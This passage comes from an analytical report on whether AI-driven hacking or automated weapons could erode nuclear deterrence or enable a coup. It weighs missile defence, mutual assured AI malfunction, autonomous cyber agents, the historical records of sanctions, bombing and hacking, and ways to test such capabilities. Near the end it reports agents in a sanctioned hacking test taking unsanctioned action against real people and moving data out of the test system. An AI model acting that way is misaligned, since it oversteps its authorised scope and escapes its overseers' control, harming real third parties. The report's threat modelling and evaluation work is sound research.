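Retaliation may not need an order from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. Hacking therefore seems more likely to delay a second strike than to prevent it, although a delay could give the attacker time to find more launchers.

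### Intercepting missiles

To stop a large Russian attack, the United States would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from cheap decoys, and destroy them all in under half an hour. Winter-Levy said the government was considering a defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thought the system might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

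Pimpale argues that AI could change the economics of missile defense. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker wins any spending race. If AI did most of the engineering and an interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender would win.

Pimpale's own figures don't support so large a change. The example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, but he suggests that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile.

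Even a tenfold cost reduction looks difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, the companies would still have to pay for production, the other 31 to 51 per cent, so total costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings there, because production costs include engineers' pay and expensive components. But his argument also requires the rival to miss out on these savings for years, and the best open models have been only months behind the closed ones.

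A state could also get around a missile defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles underwater.

### How much certainty an attacker needs

An attacker does not have to rely on a single method. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

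0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

Now add a missile defence that stops 90 per cent of the warheads launched by the survivors. Each launcher's chance of landing a warhead falls to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance that no warhead lands is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent.

This supports Pimpale's view that several imperfect systems could together threaten a state's ability to launch a second strike. But the attacker would still have a one in ten chance of losing at least one city, and could not test the whole plan beforehand. The launchers' chances of surviving are also unlikely to be independent, because if one kind of decoy fooled the attacker's sensors, many launchers might survive together.

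Experts disagree about how much retaliation a government would risk. Many academics think that even a few surviving weapons would deter an attack. American policy has long aimed at *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country by relying on an AI system's output to conclude that every Chinese weapon had been found.

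Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could change their conclusion. The outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. Deterrence between the major nuclear powers will probably survive if the leader needs many years to gain that advantage, but this is much less certain if it needs months.

States might act on fears about AI before any of these systems work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect how much risk countries will take in using AI in the nuclear domain. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, or decide to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Either policy would make retaliation more certain but also increase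 the risk of accidental war.

### Why nuclear weapons hardly protect against a coup

Nuclear deterrence works against a foreign state because that state has cities to lose. Plotters live among the people the government is supposed to protect, so a president can't use nuclear weapons to stop a coup. If the plotters were hackers, the president might not even know where they were.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. The country's tens of thousands of warheads did not help him. The coup collapsed within three days, after crowds gathered round the Russian parliament and troops did not storm it.

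Nuclear weapons may be more useful to plotters after they seize power than before. Foreign troops helped to defeat the coup attempt in Benin in 2025, but governments would be far more reluctant to send troops into a nuclear-armed state. The new rulers would benefit from this reluctance as long as foreign governments believed that the officers in charge of the weapons might obey the new regime.

The difficulty of finding nuclear-armed submarines is the best reason to doubt that one state could dominate all the others, but it offers little protection against a coup. Plotters would not need to find any submarines, so AI far too weak to disarm Russia might still be enough to paralyse the forces defending one capital.

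### Sabotaging a rival's bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes that states should deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. If one state made an aggressive attempt to pull far ahead, its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

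Rivals might start with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new model. If that failed, they could attack the power supply or bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position, and want governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities.

Iran's nuclear programme shows that states will sabotage a project they fear. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The case is weaker evidence that sabotage brings stability, because years of it did not prevent a war.

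One objection is that secret sabotage makes a poor threat, because a state that has hidden malicious software in a rival's data centre can't prove it without helping the rival to remove it. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that only 4 per cent of cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 produced political concessions, and those that did usually accompanied sanctions or military threats. Missiles are a more believable threat, but Pimpale thinks that direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start wars.

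According to Pimpale, sabotage must also come early to work, because once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the AI it needs. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may struggle to see how close a rival is to a breakthrough, so they might miss a real one or attack over an imaginary one. Mitre likewise warns that governments' perceptions of AGI could become as important as the technology itself.

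Supporters of MAIM can reply that sabotage is useful even if it deters nobody, since delaying the leader gives everyone else time to catch up. The alternatives to MAIM have problems too. Pimpale points out that the leading state has little reason to sign a treaty that benefits only those behind it. Aschenbrenner expects any arms-control agreement to be unstable while each side fears that the other will race ahead, and would prefer the democracies to keep a healthy lead. But such a lead would leave the world dependent on whoever controlled the leading democracy's AI. Aschenbrenner warns that a single political leader could control an entirely robotic army and police force and no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt.

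Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, could occasionally stop a small group. A foreign government might sabotage a company whose executives were gathering dangerous capabilities, even if the company's own government had noticed nothing. But the foreign government would be trying to limit the country's lead in AI rather than protect its constitution, and its attack might also disable AI that the army needed for defence. Executives could also use the threat of sabotage to justify even more secrecy.

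### Autonomous cyber agents

Some researchers expect states to develop *highly autonomous cyber-capable agents*, AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. In early 2026 they guessed that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, assuming that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would keep doubling about every eight months. At AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months, progress that would have taken three years would take about 21 months, so the agents may arrive sooner.

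These researchers expect the agents to help most with disruption and sabotage. An intelligence service now needs skilled people to maintain its secret access to a network for months or years, so it is reluctant to reveal that access by doing damage. If agents made access easier to gain and maintain, states could risk losing it more often. An attacker could get into many organisations in advance and wipe their data simultaneously, without one exploit that works on all of them. Destroying physical equipment would remain difficult, because many industrial plants have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure relief valves, that software cannot override.

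Agents would also improve spying, which makes up about 60 per cent of publicly attributed state cyber operations. They could sort through documents inside the victim's network and send out only the valuable ones, which would be harder to detect than copying everything. The researchers expect much less change in coercion, since a state would still lose its access by demonstrating it.

The United States and China would probably have the first such agents, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. In an illustrative timetable, countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea follow one to three years later. After three to seven years, a technically skilled person might be able to run a basic version for a few thousand dollars. If the great powers expect to have these agents to themselves for only a few months, they may decide they aren't worth building early. A small group hoping to use them against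 a state would have the same short period in which to act.

Of the risks from state rivalry, the researchers worry most about an accidental nuclear crisis. Some satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack aimed at conventional forces could also blind nuclear ones. The victim might conclude that a first strike had begun and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves little time to find out what happened.

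A coup by hacking could cause the same mistake. If plotters shut down their own country's military networks during an international crisis, the country's officers might blame a foreign enemy. That enemy might not know who controlled the country's nuclear weapons.

### Countries without the strongest models

Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor guaranteed access to one's models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that, as of early June, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to 12 main partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The US government had access, Britain's AISI had tested the model, and Anthropic had offered it to the European Union. Most other governments and central banks had to prepare for attacks by AI that they could not examine.

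Chatham House sees two options for these middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for advanced AI. Or they can work together by sharing warnings, forming joint teams to respond to attacks, and negotiating with AI companies as a bloc. Chatham House favours cooperation, partly because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days after it published this view, the US export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for everyone.

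Chinese open-weight models make middle powers less dependent, because nobody can take back a model a government has already downloaded. But these models lag behind the best closed ones and would miss some of the flaws that a better-equipped attacker could find. A middle power still depends on a few foreign companies, and the governments that regulate them, for the strongest protection. A small group that gained control of one of those companies could cut off another country's defenders from its models without defeating that country's army.

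## How the capabilities compare with conventional state coercion

States already use police, prisons, troops, trade embargoes and bombing to make people obey. The record of these methods is a standard for judging what hacking or new weapons could add.

Political scientists call the use of threats or harm to make an opponent do something *compellence*, as distinct from deterring the opponent from acting. Compellence works only if the opponent decides to give in, whereas an army that has been disabled loses whatever it decides. Most research on sanctions, bombing and hacking is about compellence, so it is most relevant to a group that hopes to force a government to yield while the government's army is intact.

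### Coercing a population and coercing a government

A state coerces its own people mainly through police, courts and prisons. The pressure is constant and personal because officers can go to someone's home and take them away. This requires many staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time, or one for every 180 of the country's roughly 16 million inhabitants. It also had well over 100,000 informants.

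A state rarely has police in another country, so to get something from that country's government, it has to make refusal harmful enough that the leaders change their minds. It usually does this through sanctions, air strikes or the threat of invasion. These methods can work without control of the other country's territory.

Coup plotters would need both kinds of coercion, because they would first have to defeat or intimidate a government and then rule its people.

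### The record of sanctions

Sanctions need few officials because banks and companies do most of the enforcement by refusing to trade with the target. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, counted 596 in force at the end of 2023, 47 per cent of them American. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, reviewed the research and found that sanctions usually do large and lasting damage to the target's economy and little to the sender's. But this damage often doesn't change the target's policy.

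Scholars disagree about how often sanctions succeed. An influential study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. By his count, force had settled 18 of the others, eight showed no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott defended the original study, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The think tank CNAS (2019) put the academic consensus at about 40 per cent, but at only 20 per cent for most targeted sanctions, such as bans on luxury goods.

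Much of the disagreement about how often sanctions work is about what to count. If a country gives in after both sanctions and an invasion, Pape does not count the sanctions as a success. Felbermayr and colleagues report that imposed sanctions work in around a quarter of cases, but that the rate is over half when threats are included. Suppose a state threatens 100 governments with sanctions. If 40 give in immediately, and 15 of the other 60 give in after sanctions begin, the imposed sanctions have succeeded 25 per cent of the time, but the policy as a whole has succeeded 55 per cent of the time.

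The aim also makes a difference. Sanctions over human rights have done better than sanctions meant to bring down a regime, which frequently fail.

### The record of bombing

Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) covers attempts to coerce states from the air between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes its count of 19 successes in 53 attempts, or 36 per cent. Coercion was more likely to work when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. The vulnerability of the target's civilians made no difference.

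In *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape draws a similar lesson from the 40 strategic air campaigns he had studied, from the First World War to 1991. The most successful approach was *denial*, or convincing the enemy that its military plan will fail. *Punishment*, or hurting civilians or the economy until the government gives in, rarely worked, and neither did killing or isolating the enemy's leaders.

Vietnam is his clearest example. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop North Vietnam from supporting a guerrilla war in the South. Similar bombing in 1972 killed fewer civilians but helped bring the North to negotiate. By then, the North had switched to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together. In Afghanistan in 2001, a month of strikes on the Taliban's command sites failed to kill its top leaders. The Taliban's front lines collapsed within days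 once American aircraft began supporting local ground forces.

Critics think Pape overstates how well denial works. Air University's *Bombing to Win* argues that coercion has failed if the enemy surrenders only after a decisive defeat, and that denial therefore failed in the Second World War. This criticism does not support the view that punishment works.

Coup plotters want a change of leadership, which the records of sanctions and bombing suggest is among the hardest things to get by coercion. The bombing record also suggests that plotters would do better with denial, which stops the army from fighting, than with punishment, which makes civilians suffer. Hackers could attempt denial by cutting off army commanders' information, or punishment by cutting off a city's electricity. In most of the bombing campaigns Pape studied, even denial required troops on the ground.

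### How often hacking has won concessions

The main record of hacking between states is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and others compile from public reports. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen 2019) uses a version with 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11 of these (4 per cent) appeared to win even a temporary political concession, and none did so by hacking alone.

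The percentage depends heavily on how many operations the dataset includes. An earlier book by Valeriano, Jensen and Maness gave a success rate of 5.7 per cent across 192 episodes, which also comes to 11 successes. Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a review of the book, called this finding misleading. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a newer version of the dataset, covering 2000 to 2020. As the dataset grew from 266 incidents to 433, the share with concessions fell from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent. Both shares work out to about 12 concessions, so the 167 added incidents seem to have included none.

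Most of the incidents are espionage, in which the attacker makes no demand, so it would be fairer to count only attempts to do serious harm. Valeriano and Jensen class 35 of their 272 operations as *degradation*, meaning attempts to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or their functions. If all 11 concessions came from those 35 operations, the success rate would be 31 per cent, not far below that of bombing. This is the highest rate the figures allow, and other kinds of pressure helped the hackers each time.

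Hackers might also help to win a war without forcing any concession. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) tested this on the conflict in eastern Ukraine, using data on 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 violent events, mostly between 2014 and 2016. They counted each side's cyberattacks and acts of violence per day, then tested whether a rise in one daily count predicted a change in another, allowing for elections, ceasefires and holidays.

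Violence by one side predicted violence by the other, with government operations accounting for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence over 30 days. Cyberattacks by either side accounted for at most 2 per cent of the variation in violence, and the two sides' hackers did not even seem to respond to each other. Data from Syria's civil war, covering 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave similar results.

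Kostyuk and Zhukov also conducted 14 interviews to find out why the attacks had so little effect. Some experts said that Ukraine's hackers lacked money and that much of the country's Soviet-era industrial equipment was offline. The leader of a volunteer group said he had offered to work with Ukraine's security service, without success. Others thought that Russia had never seriously tried, because destructive attacks could have cut off valuable sources of intelligence.

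Most of the attacks in the study were simple, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working. The study is therefore good evidence that constant low-level hacking is not useful, but weak evidence about a single attack designed to disable an army. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that in the larger war that began in 2022, Russia's disruptive cyberattacks may have helped modestly with the initial invasion but did negligible damage afterwards.

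### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods from the point of view of whoever uses them. The last column is mostly conjecture, since nobody has built such a force.

| | Police and prisons | Ground forces | Sanctions | Bombing | Hacking | New automated weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | Very many | Very many | Few officials, but many firms must comply | Thousands | A small team, or fewer with AI | Few, if machines also do the manufacturing |
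| Cost | High and permanent | Very high | Usually low | High | Varies enormously | High until production is running |
| Speed | Hours for an arrest | Days to months | Months to years | Hours to strike, often months to coerce | Seconds to strike, often months to prepare | Minutes to strike, months or years to build |
| Precision | One person at a time | Moderate | Low | High with modern weapons | High only if the attacker knows the system well | Unknown |
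| Is the threat believed? | Yes, from daily experience | Usually, if troops are in place | Often | Usually | Rarely without a demonstration | Probably only after a demonstration |
| Can it be repeated? | Every day | Until losses are too great | Yes, but the target adapts | While bombs last | Until the victim repairs the flaws | While machines and supplies last |
| Does it hold territory? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Only if machines can patrol for months |
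| How easily does the victim recover? | Slowly | Slowly | By finding other trading partners | By rebuilding, often over years | Often within hours or weeks | Depends on the weapon |

The cost of hacking is especially uncertain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions estimates for offensive operations that vary by a factor of about a million.

Like sanctions and bombing, hacking can do harm from a distance but cannot occupy territory. A large automated force would be more like an army, except that it might need hardly any people. A group could combine the two by paralysing the military's communications for a night while its own automated force took the capital. Each method would cover a weakness of the other, but the group would have to be good at both.

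### What would change with superhuman hacking

All of these studies describe hacking by people, before AI could do much of the work. Some of their findings may not apply to a superhuman attacker.

The newer incident dataset grades severity from one to ten, where ten means mass death caused directly by a cyberattack. Few incidents reach five or six and none is higher, so the dataset cannot show what extremely severe attacks would achieve. Kostyuk and Zhukov compare cyberattacks in Ukraine to aircraft in the First World War, which armies used for reconnaissance before they learned how much aircraft could do in battle.

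Superhuman AI would also remove some practical obstacles. It could make up for a shortage of skilled hackers, shorten preparation and replace exploits as defenders repaired the flaws. Plotters might also be less cautious than states, regardless of skill. A group planning to seize power in one night could use everything it had, while an intelligence service may hold back to protect its access.

Other findings should hold however good the hackers are. Hacking still could not hold territory unless it gave the attackers control of machines that could. Victims would still weigh the harm against what they were told to give up, and leaders who expect prison or death after a coup have a great deal to lose by yielding. They would also need assurance that yielding would end the attacks. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, lists a credible commitment to lift sanctions among the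 three things that make them effective. Blackmailers who could break in again at any time would struggle to make a similar commitment.

The states behind the 11 successful operations in Valeriano and Jensen's data could also apply pressure through sanctions, diplomacy or military threats. A small group of company executives or criminals would have none of these options unless its AI also gave it weapons. A head of state planning a coup would have more options, but could not impose trade sanctions on the country's own army.

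A superhuman attacker might disable the army and take power without anybody's agreement. The studies of concessions provide very little evidence about that possibility.

### Why a hacking threat is hard to make

A hacker cannot coerce a victim with a flaw that stays secret ("secrets cannot coerce", as an article in War on the Rocks put it), but revealing the flaw helps the victim fix it.

According to Kostyuk and Zhukov, coercion works only if the victim expects the punishment and believes that compliance will prevent it. But hackers, they add, rely on surprise and often hide their identity to avoid retaliation, which leaves the victim unsure whom to obey.

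A calculation illustrates how far superhuman ability might help. Suppose an attack would do the government 100 units of harm and yielding would do it 50. If the group only claims to have an exploit, and the government gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, the expected harm from an attack is 10 and the government refuses. If the group demonstrates its only exploit, the government has a 60 per cent chance of fixing the flaw in time. The expected harm is then 40, so the government still refuses.

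Now suppose the government knows that the group has four more exploits in reserve. It has a 60 per cent chance of closing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one still works is

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 per cent,

so the expected damage is about 87 and the government is better off yielding. An AI that could produce exploits faster than defenders could fix flaws would therefore make hacking threats much more believable. The government might still disconnect the threatened systems, and it would have to take the group's word that the reserve existed.

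Attackers can also reveal that a weakness exists without revealing how it works. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses they found in this way, and people took them seriously partly because both companies were well known. An anonymous blackmailer would have less credibility, but could gain some by decrypting a few secret messages. Cryptography can take years to replace, so such a threat would last much longer than one based on an ordinary software flaw.

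Criminals who use *ransomware* avoid this difficulty by doing the harm first. They encrypt a victim's data and then demand money to restore it, so fixing the original flaw does not undo the damage. In April 2022, a criminal group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies. It demanded $10 million, later $20 million, and said it intended to overthrow the government. The new president declared a national emergency, and the government refused to pay. Important tax and customs systems were down for about two months.

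Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so Conti had no military to overpower. It still did not come close to taking power, because the police, courts and civil servants kept working for the elected government. Conti's hackers were ordinary criminals, and they may have talked of overthrowing the government only to pressure it into paying. Even so, the attack shows how much disruption a government can survive when no other group is ready to replace it.

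### Blackmail by threat of mass harm

A group might instead threaten to kill so many people that no government would dare refuse its demands. The closest historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, because it had a weapon capable of mass killing and wanted to rule.

Aum first tried elections, running 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, including its founder, Shoko Asahara. All of them lost. It later organised itself into "ministries" modelled on those of the state. In June 1994, its members killed eight people by releasing nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule in a land dispute involving the cult. They carried out the subway attack the following March, apparently hoping to disrupt the police raid, but more than 2,000 officers went ahead with it two days later. Police arrested Asahara in May, and Japan executed him and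 12 of his followers in 2018.

Aum had around 10,000 followers in Japan, far more than the small groups considered here. Even after the subway attack, the police and army kept obeying the government, and the public did not turn to the cult. But Aum never really tested blackmail, because it hid its responsibility for the attacks and made no demand that the government could have met. Its weapon was also much less deadly than the cult had hoped, so we cannot infer from this case how a government would respond to a believable threat against millions of people.

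A threat to kill a city's population might force a government to resign, at least for a time, but it would be much less useful for governing afterwards. If a mayor ignored the new rulers' orders or tax officials stayed at home, carrying out the threat would be wildly out of proportion and would destroy part of what the group wanted to rule. Officials could therefore disobey in many small ways without expecting the group to respond. The Stasi, by contrast, could threaten one person with the loss of a job or a year in prison, and could carry out the threat the next morning.

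The group would also be easier to find once it took power, because its leaders would have to give orders, meet officials and appear in public, whereas blackmailers can make demands from hiding. Anyone near the new leaders might try to arrest them, betting that they would not carry out their threat. The leaders would need reliable guards, and Aum's experience suggests that having a deadly weapon does little to help a group get them.

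### Coercion without people who can refuse

Police, prison guards, soldiers and pilots can refuse to take part in coercion. As Forethought points out, even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going. Each group can limit what the ruler does, often without openly disobeying, because rulers avoid giving orders they expect people to refuse.

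On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were ready to stop them, but local officials held them back because the crowd was much larger than expected and Berlin had given no clear order. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi still had its staff and files, but the people who ran the state were no longer willing to use the amount of force needed to save it.

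Soldiers who refuse orders do not always prevent a crackdown. In Beijing in the spring of 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him, other officers took the army in, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. But when a government has to replace a general and bring in other units, their commanders might refuse too. South Korea's president faced a similar problem in 2024, when soldiers did little to carry out his martial law orders.

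Automated forces would change the risk of refusal more than the speed or cost of coercion. Suppose a crackdown requires ten units, each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all ten will obey only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Machines running the same AI model are likely to make the same choice everywhere. If they always do, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, all ten will obey 80 per cent of the time. The real difference may be smaller because human units also influence one another, though soldiers can change their minds when they see the crowd.

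Hacking alone would not remove this check, because soldiers can still decide to resist without their networks. The check disappears only when machines do the fighting and policing, whether the group has built them or taken them over. Unlike Aum, a group with enough of these machines could arrest officials, guard buildings and patrol streets without first persuading anyone to help.

Designers could make the machines refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Forethought recommends such rules and expects there to be pressure for military AI to obey the law. In one of its scenarios, however, a head of state pushes for robot soldiers to follow his orders while the armed forces are rushing to deploy them. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The few people who approved the training,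 possibly including the head of state, would have decided months earlier whether the robots would carry out an illegal order, whereas thousands of human soldiers would have a say in that decision.

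## How the capabilities could be assessed

Most public tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure how well a model can hack. A perfect score on all of them would support only the first of the argument's five premises, because these tests don't measure who controls the model, what an army depends on or how its officers would react. High scores may not carry over even to ordinary security work. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which describes a British trial, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws.

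### What would count as evidence

Premise 1, that AI surpasses the best human teams, would be more plausible if a model beat elite hackers on new, well-defended targets, or if engineers built a weapon from an AI's design and it worked with few changes. It would be less plausible if the best human teams kept winning on the hardest targets while models improved on everything else.

An auditor can assess exclusive access (premise 2) mostly from records. If a developer starts using a model internally on 1 March and the military's testers receive it on 1 June, the developer's leaders have had a three-month lead, which an auditor can establish without testing the model. Confidence in the premise should rise if such gaps are growing and few people can see what the leaders do with the model, and fall if several independent bodies get each model as soon as the developer has it.

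To judge military effect (premise 3), assessors need to find out whether a unit can still do its job after an attack. An exercise in which a simulated attack left a brigade unable to move would support the premise far more than one in which testers read the brigade's email. If the brigade carried on by landline and messenger, the result would count against the premise. For new weapons, a useful measure is the time a builder takes to go from a finished design to a hundred machines that work outdoors.

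Researchers cannot run a coup as an experiment, so evidence about whether the effect would overpower the armed forces (premise 4) has to come from history, exercises and changes in the forces themselves. The premise gains support whenever a military replaces soldiers who could refuse to do a job with machines that a few people control. It loses support if officers in realistic exercises ignore orders they cannot confirm and quickly organise against the plotters.

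Whether the state could respond in time (premise 5) depends on how long the plotters need and how long the defenders need to notice, disconnect and recover. Regular drills could measure the defenders' time. A recovery time of two hours, but not two weeks, would be reassuring against a plan that takes a night.

### Hacking tests, from single tasks to live networks

Tests of isolated tasks take the fewest resources and are the easiest to repeat. AISI's suite of short hacking tasks is useful for tracking progress between models. But AISI cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and has little trouble with others that people find hard. The time an expert needs for a task is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it will be for a model.

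A cyber range with active defenders comes closer to a real attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compares the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had to capture *flags*, hidden markers that prove an intruder has reached a machine. On a simulated network of 30 computers with no defender, it captured 20 of 30 flags. A defender on a single computer made little difference. When one defender controlled all the computers, or each computer had its own, the attacker captured none.

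Results were mixed on two professional training ranges. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from taking over all 16 computers to none. In a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its previous speed, and the attacker took over 45 per cent fewer machines.

The study is good evidence that tests on undefended ranges can greatly exaggerate what an attacker would achieve, but it may also exaggerate the value of defence. The defenders knew the networks and had administrators' passwords, and on the professional ranges they started half an hour before the attacker. Nearly all the researchers work for companies that sell AI security tools or training ranges. On the 30-computer network, the winning defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, yet the test scored this as complete success because the attacker captured nothing.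 An army that cut itself off in the same way would help the plotters, so a test of this threat should also record whether the network's proper users can still communicate.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges with protective software on individual machines, found that models could alter their attacks to get past that software. But the models' results varied widely from run to run, and their attacks left warning signs a defender could notice.

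Authorised exercises on real networks remove much of the doubt about realism. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test on a copy of AISI's own systems. The AI started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's files. One model found a five-step way to do this for less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the AI agent's activity, while a more advanced one identified some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. Recording which defences failed gives more information about stealth than a success rate alone.

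In the British trial, teams from nine organisations used AI to examine real government code for a month. They made 407 findings at a cost of £13,000, though other protections already covered some of the weaknesses. The trial shows how cheaply AI can find flaws, but it did not test whether anyone could have used those flaws to disrupt a public service.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA is using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. The agency is also evaluating how well the model can identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This is the closest existing test to the hacking path, but public accounts of the results conflict. Because testers are limited in what they may damage, even the full results might provide little evidence about premise 3.

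Realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI switches off developers' safety filters and gives models access to the open internet to see what a capable attacker could do. In July 2026 it detected data leaving a test system and found that agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A similar escape during a test on a live military network could be far more dangerous, so there is good reason to test on copies of the network first.

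### Trials with people

A randomised trial can show how much AI adds to people's abilities. The clearest example is a biology trial that gave some novices AI and others only the internet. Researchers could test hacking teams in the same way. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need about 62 teams in each group. Recruiting 124 novice teams is feasible, but recruiting that many elite teams probably isn't.

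Such trials are most relevant to outsiders, who would combine AI with modest skills. Company leaders might have AI that needs no human help, so a contest between AI and people is a better test for them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a contest on a university network of about 8,000 machines, in which an AI system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human participants. This tests premise 1 directly, but the ten participants probably did not include the world's best hackers, and one of them still did better than the AI.

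### Engineering design

Toby Simonds's *LLMs for Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models could design amateur rockets in a simulator, to reach a set altitude or land at a chosen point. The leading general-purpose models of the time did worse than human experts, but a much smaller model did better than the experts after Simonds trained it on the simulator. The result suggests that AI can become very good at a design problem when a computer can score each attempt immediately, though it doesn't show that the rockets would work outside the simulator.

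There is no well-known public test in which an AI designs a conventional weapon and someone then builds it and tries it out. Defence laboratories may run such tests in secret, and publishing one could help people who want to build weapons. Researchers could learn much of what they need from harmless machines. They could ask an AI to design a rescue drone, give the plans to an independent workshop, and count the rounds of changes needed before the drone works in wind and rain. A second workshop could then try to make a hundred, to find out how much of the time saved in design is lost in production.

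### Wargames and expert forecasts

A wargame puts people in the role of decision-makers and records their choices. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran one in which 580 players led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret exploit for hacking the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not lead players to rush into using nuclear weapons. Teams that had an exploit and trusted it too much were the greater danger because they planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's forces.

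Plotters might likewise overestimate an untested capability and act too soon. The game cannot show whether an exploit would work, because the organisers decide that in advance. In a wargame about a coup, organisers could put officers in separate rooms, send them contradictory orders and measure how long they take to agree on whom to obey. That would provide some evidence about premise 4, although the players would know that nobody will shoot or imprison them for choosing the wrong side.

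Forecasts can cover events that no test can reproduce. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most did not expect AI to do that before 2030, but testing showed that a model released in April 2025 already could.

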